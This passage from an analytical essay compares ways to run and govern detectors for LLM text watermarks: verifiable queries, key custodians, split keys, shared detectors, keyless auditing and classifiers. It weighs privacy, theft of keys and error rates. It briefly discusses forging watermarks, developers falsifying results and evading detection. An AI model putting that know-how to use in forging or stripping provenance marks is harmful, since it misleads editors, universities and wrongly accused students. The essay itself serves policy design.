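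The outside body can also measure missed watermarks by using the developer's model as an ordinary customer and submitting its output to the detector. It should report the results by language and type of text. Räz (*Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks*, 2024) suspects that misses are more common in formulaic writing and in languages with fewer speakers, because both may leave a model less choice between words. The paper cites estimates of 0.92 bits of entropy per character for the King James Bible, 1.78 for Jane Austen and 2.12 for James Joyce. It is still a conjecture that such differences matter much for real detectors, and blind samples would be a good way to test it.

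If a dishonest outside body published a false error rate, others could check it by repeating the test. A dishonest developer is harder to catch, because blind samples measure average accuracy. A company could answer 10,000 requests honestly and lie about one, and the error rate would not expose the lie. Räz imagines a company that falsely says its model wrote the old dissertation of an official who wants to regulate it, but admits that the example is a bit contrived.

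### Answers that users can check

Luan and colleagues designed VOW for organisations that want to check confidential documents without showing them to the developer. The developer first publishes a signed record that commits it to one key and one threshold. VOW's watermark sorts possible next tokens into green and red, using the key and the two preceding tokens, and the model favours green ones. A check works like this:

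1. The user's software turns each three-token sequence into a number *h* and raises it to a random power *r*, which hides the words.
2. The developer raises the result to the power of its key *k*. It sends back (*h*^*r*)^*k*, with a proof that it used the key in the published record.
3. The software removes *r*, which leaves *h*^*k*, and works out from this whether the token is green.
4. It counts the green tokens and applies the published threshold.

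The developer learns roughly how long the text is but not what it contains. It can refuse to answer, but it can't pass off a wrong answer as a right one. The user can save the exchange, so anyone with the text can recheck the result later without the developer's help. At a target false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the detector found 99.4% of marked 200-token texts and wrongly flagged six texts in a million.

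This would deal with the lie about the dissertation, but it makes forgery easier because the user sees whether each token is green. The requests are also disguised, so the developer can't tell when someone is testing variations of one text. Offering VOW to a few vetted bodies would therefore be safer than offering it to everyone.

VOW also can't check the watermarks in Claude or Gemini, which work differently. A developer would have to adopt a new watermark, and might not like its effect on quality. In tests on a small model, VOW's watermark cut the share of school maths problems answered correctly from 81% to 78%.

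### A custodian with a copy of the key

Räz proposes an independent clearing-house for watermarks. Companies would give it their keys, or it would create keys and issue them to the companies.

When the editor submits an article, the clearing-house tests it against every key and reports which company's watermark it found, if any. This should take little computing. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) describes a similar service for computer code and reports a test time of about 40 milliseconds per key, so 20 keys would take less than a second.

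The clearing-house would see the article and know who was asking about it. At least in Claude's case, it would not learn who had prompted the model, because the watermark contains no customer identity or conversation data, according to InfoQ (2026). But its records would still show which newspapers suspect which writers, and that information is sensitive.

Räz argues that a clearing-house would prevent developers from inventing positive results, which is true as long as developers can't choose their keys freely. A developer that could choose might try thousands of keys until one happened to flag the official's dissertation. The clearing-house should therefore generate keys at random, preferably in front of witnesses.

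The clearing-house can't stop a developer from selling unmarked text to favoured customers. Räz calls this "ghostwriting access" and expects it to sell for a high price if watermarks become standard. A company could also mark this text with a second, undisclosed key.

A dishonest clearing-house could lie about a result as easily as a developer can now. It could also forge the watermark of every company in the scheme, and so could a hacker who copied the keys.

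*Multi-Designated Detector Watermarking for Language Models* describes a way to limit that damage by giving each custodian its own detection key. If someone steals one key, forgeries made with it might fool that custodian, but the others would still reject them. However, custodians are by design unable to prove a result to anyone else, so that users can deny having used the model. This protects privacy, but it is a serious drawback in a disciplinary hearing, where the student needs evidence that other people can examine.

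### A split key

Several custodians can divide a key so that none of them can use it alone. Suppose the key is 7. The developer picks a random number, say 5, and gives three custodians the shares

7 + 5 = 12, 7 + 2 × 5 = 17 and 7 + 3 × 5 = 22

Any two custodians can recover the key. With the first two shares, for example, the key is 2 × 12 − 17 = 7. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the key.

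If two custodians put the key back together whenever the editor submits an article, the computer they use becomes the new weak point. VOW's arithmetic suggests a better way. If one custodian holds *a*, another holds *b*, and *a* + *b* = *k*, each can raise the disguised number to its own share, and the editor's software multiplies the answers:

*h*^*a* × *h*^*b* = *h*^(*a* + *b*) = *h*^*k*

The custodians never reassemble the key and never see the article. A thief who broke into one custodian would get a useless number. A dishonest custodian could send back a wrong answer, but a proof like VOW's would expose it. A custodian could also refuse to take part, so it makes sense to have three and require only two.

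Splitting the key doesn't limit what the developer can do, because the developer must keep a complete copy for its model to generate each word.

TextSeal, by Milis and colleagues, splits the watermark instead of the key. Each of its two keys detects part of the mark, so Meta could give a custodian a copy of one and keep both. The custodian could then test texts without Meta, and if a thief used the custodian's key to forge the mark, Meta might notice the imbalance between the two parts. But the custodian would miss more marked texts than Meta does, and an editor would have to go back to Meta for the stronger test.

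### A shared detector

Google's SynthID is the closest thing to a shared detector today. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, names Apple, ElevenLabs and OpenAI among its partners, but Google runs the public checking site. OpenAI's checker covered only OpenAI's content when it launched in May (OpenAI, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026).

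Under joint governance, a board with members from each company would set the thresholds, decide who may use the detector and publish its error rates. An editor would submit an article once, and the service would test it for every member's watermark. Whoever hosted the service would see the article. If the host was one of the companies, it would also learn which rivals' output people were worried about.

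Each company should have its own watermark key. If they all shared one, any company could forge another's watermark, and a positive result would show only that one of their models had probably helped with the text. A hacker who stole the shared key would also compromise every company's watermark.

The members also share an interest in a weak detector, since none of them wants its customers caught. A board of developers could agree on a threshold that missed most edited text and describe this, perhaps sincerely, as caution about false accusations. An outside body should measure the errors in either case.

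In a less ambitious version, companies share only the service that takes in text to be checked. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, proposes a "Centralized Verifier" run by a trusted authority, which companies could choose to join. The authority would look for signed metadata and, if it found none, send the text to each company's detector. Puccetti also suggests a looser arrangement in which several third parties offer this service, so that companies would have less to standardise.

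No company has to give up its key under either plan, so there is no central store of keys to steal. But the developers still provide the answers, and every participating company receives every text. A patient who wanted to know whether AI had written a medical summary would be sending it to six companies instead of one.

### TTP-Detect

An outsider may be able to detect a watermark without its key if the watermark changes the model's writing enough for another program to pick up the difference. Wang, Ren and colleagues built such a system (*Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings*, 2026) and called it TTP-Detect, after "trusted third party". The developer has to let the auditor use its model with the watermark on or off, but doesn't reveal the key or the method.

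The auditor first takes 6,000 passages from a collection of web text and asks the model to continue each one, once with the watermark and once without. It uses these pairs to train a small language model to tell marked from unmarked text. Then, when someone submits a text:

1. The auditor sends the first 50 tokens to the developer's model and asks for 16 marked and 16 unmarked continuations.
2. The small model converts the submitted text and all 32 continuations into lists of numbers, which the auditor treats as points in space.
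3. One test looks at the seven continuations closest to the submitted text and calculates how many are marked, giving more weight to the nearest.
4. Two more tests measure whether the text lies closer to the marked group as a whole or to the unmarked group.
5. A fourth test uses another language model to measure how predictable each token is. It compares the average, and how much it varies, with the two groups.
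6. The auditor combines the four scores into one and flags the text if the total exceeds a threshold.

The whole process takes about eight seconds, most of it spent generating the continuations. Wang and colleagues tried it on seven watermarks, using two open models and two collections of text. These are the results for four of the watermarks across those combinations:

| Watermark | Marked texts caught | Unmarked texts wrongly flagged |
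|---|---|---|
| SymMark | 100% | 0% |
| KGW (Kirchenbauer and colleagues' scheme) | 98–100% | 0–5% |
| SynthID-Text | 86–91% | 7–22% |
| Unbiased | 78–87% | 13–24% |

The first two results are impressive for a method that works without the key. The SynthID-Text result matters more because Gemini and Claude use versions of that watermark, and this result is far too weak to justify accusing anyone. If a university tested 1,000 essays, 10 of them watermarked, TTP-Detect would correctly flag about 9 and wrongly flag about 69, even at the lowest error rate in the table. A stricter threshold would reduce the false flags but miss more of the watermarked essays.

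The tests also didn't measure how often TTP-Detect would flag human writing, the case students care about most. The unmarked texts came from the same language models with the watermark turned off.

Better watermarks may make it harder for auditors to work without the key. TTP-Detect relies on traces that a watermark leaves in the text, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it works less well on watermarks designed to leave few. Räz describes a scheme for which, provably, no efficient method can distinguish the output from ordinary text without the key. A developer that adopted it would prevent auditors without the key from detecting the watermark, perhaps unintentionally.

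TTP-Detect is less independent of the developer than it looks. The developer receives roughly the first 40 words of every submitted text. If the developer recognised the auditor's account, it could supply samples with a different watermark from the one its customers get, and the auditor would learn to look for the wrong watermark. The auditor also needs to train a new detector for each combination of model and watermark. But a hacker who broke into the auditor's systems would find submitted texts and no keys.

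OpenAI's textGrain would be a good place to try the method, because companies using OpenAI's models through its API can already turn the watermark on. Anthropic marks Claude's text everywhere, so it would have to create a switch for the trial.

### Commercial classifiers

Firms such as Pangram and GPTZero already check text without the AI developer's help, and they see both the text and the result. Their detectors have no key for a hacker to steal, but a stolen copy of the program would help people evade detection.

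These firms are independent of AI developers, but their tools are usually closed. *Multi-Designated Detector Watermarking for Language Models* reported in 2024 that GPTZero and similar detectors offered no guarantee of accuracy, and that students had already faced false accusations. Classifiers have changed since then, so older error rates may no longer apply. The firms also earn their money from people who want to catch AI users, and none from the people accused.

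Blind samples can test classifiers too, and any customer can submit them unless the contract forbids it. Classifiers would be most useful as a second opinion alongside a watermark detector, because the two make mistakes for different reasons. A watermark detector wrongly flags a human text when its words happen to score well under a secret key, while a classifier does so when a person writes like a machine. If each flags 1% of human texts and their errors are independent, both will flag about one human text in 10,000. A university that required both flags would accuse far fewer innocent students, but it would also miss more cheating.

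### Who would hold each power

| Design | Key or model access | Runs the test | Chooses who may ask | Measures errors | Publishes error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind samples | Developer | Developer | Developer, within the law | Outside body | Outside body |
| Copy of the key | Developer and custodian | Custodian | Custodian | Custodian, or a separate body | Whoever measures them |
| Split key | Developer has all of it, custodians have shares | Custodians together | Custodians together | Custodians, or a separate body | Whoever measures them |
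| Shared detector | Each developer, and the joint service | Joint service | Joint board | Joint board, unless it admits outsiders | Joint board |
| TTP-Detect | Developer has the key, auditor can use the model | Auditor | Auditor | Auditor | Auditor |
| Commercial classifier | No key; vendor has the program | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor, or customers | Vendor, or customers if the contract allows |

A custodian that runs the detector shouldn't be the only one to measure its errors, because it would have the same reason to hide them as a developer has now. Someone else can also test the detector with blind samples under any of the other designs.

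### Stolen keys

A clearing-house that holds many companies' keys is a much more valuable target than any one company. Suppose that six companies each have an independent 1% chance of having their key stolen in a given year. The chance that all six keys are stolen in the same year is about one in a trillion. If a clearing-house holds copies of all six and has the same 1% chance of a break-in, that chance rises to about one in 100. These percentages are invented, but the increase would be large with any realistic ones.

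Splitting the keys removes most of the added risk. If thieves need key shares from two of three custodians, and each custodian has a 1% chance of a break-in each year, they would succeed in about one year in 3,400, provided the custodians replace their shares every year. This assumes the break-ins are independent, so the custodians shouldn't all run the same software or hire the same security firm.

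A custodian that handled only appeals would also be safer than one that answered every query, because it could keep its keys on a computer with no internet connection and test a few disputed texts a day.

### Capture and closure

A custodian depends on developers for its keys, and perhaps for its income, so it may hesitate to publish an embarrassing error rate. Users could also capture it. For example, if universities paid most of the fees, the custodian might lower its threshold to catch more students. Governments might want to know which newspapers were checking which leaked documents. VOW's disguised requests would protect the documents, but the custodian would still know who had asked and when.

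A custodian could also run out of money. The EU's Code specifies what a developer must do when it withdraws a detector, but a custodian is not a signatory. A custodian should have a named successor and enough money set aside to keep running during the handover before it accepts any keys. Otherwise, several companies' keys could end up with a liquidator who doesn't know what they are.

### Changing keys

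Any secret-key watermark requires somebody to create, distribute, securely store and replace keys, as *Position* (2026), a paper about watermarks for 3D scenes, notes. If a developer switches to a new key before the custodian has it, the custodian's detector will report no watermark in the model's new text until the key arrives. The developer should have to wait to switch until the custodian has tested the new key on sample texts.

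Old keys have to stay in use because old texts do, and each additional key adds to the false positives. *MarkTune* (2025) tested text marked with one key against ten other keys, at a target false positive rate of 1%, and each wrong key flagged about 1% of the texts. If six companies changed their keys every year for four years, the clearing-house would have 24. At a false positive rate of 0.1% each, it would wrongly flag

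1 − 0.999²⁴ ≈ 2.4%

of unmarked texts. To keep the total near 0.1%, it would need a rate of about 0.004% for each key, and would miss more watermarks as a result. When it knows a text's date, it can at least leave out the keys that came into use later.

A dishonest user could exploit the same arithmetic. Luan and colleagues warn that someone could test a text against several published records and report only the result they wanted. The rules should require users to choose the text and keys before testing, and to report every result.

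### Blame for a false accusation

When a developer runs the detector, a wrongly accused student knows whom to blame, but adding a custodian makes responsibility harder to assign. The developer can say that its watermark was sound, the custodian that it followed the developer's instructions, and the university that it trusted the custodian.

A contract could divide responsibility in advance. The developer would be responsible for the watermark and for any key it lost. The custodian would have to run the right version of the test and report honest error rates, and the university would decide what to do about the result. The custodian would also give the student a signed file listing the keys it tested, the threshold it used, and the measured error rate for texts of that length.

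A custodian should also state exactly what a positive result means. Under *DHMark* (2026), a proposed public-key watermark, it means only that the text contains evidence authorised by the issuer, not that the issuer's model produced the whole document. The distinction matters because a student may have written most of an essay and asked Claude for one paragraph. If the university punishes the student for the whole essay, the university has made the mistake, not the developer or the custodian.
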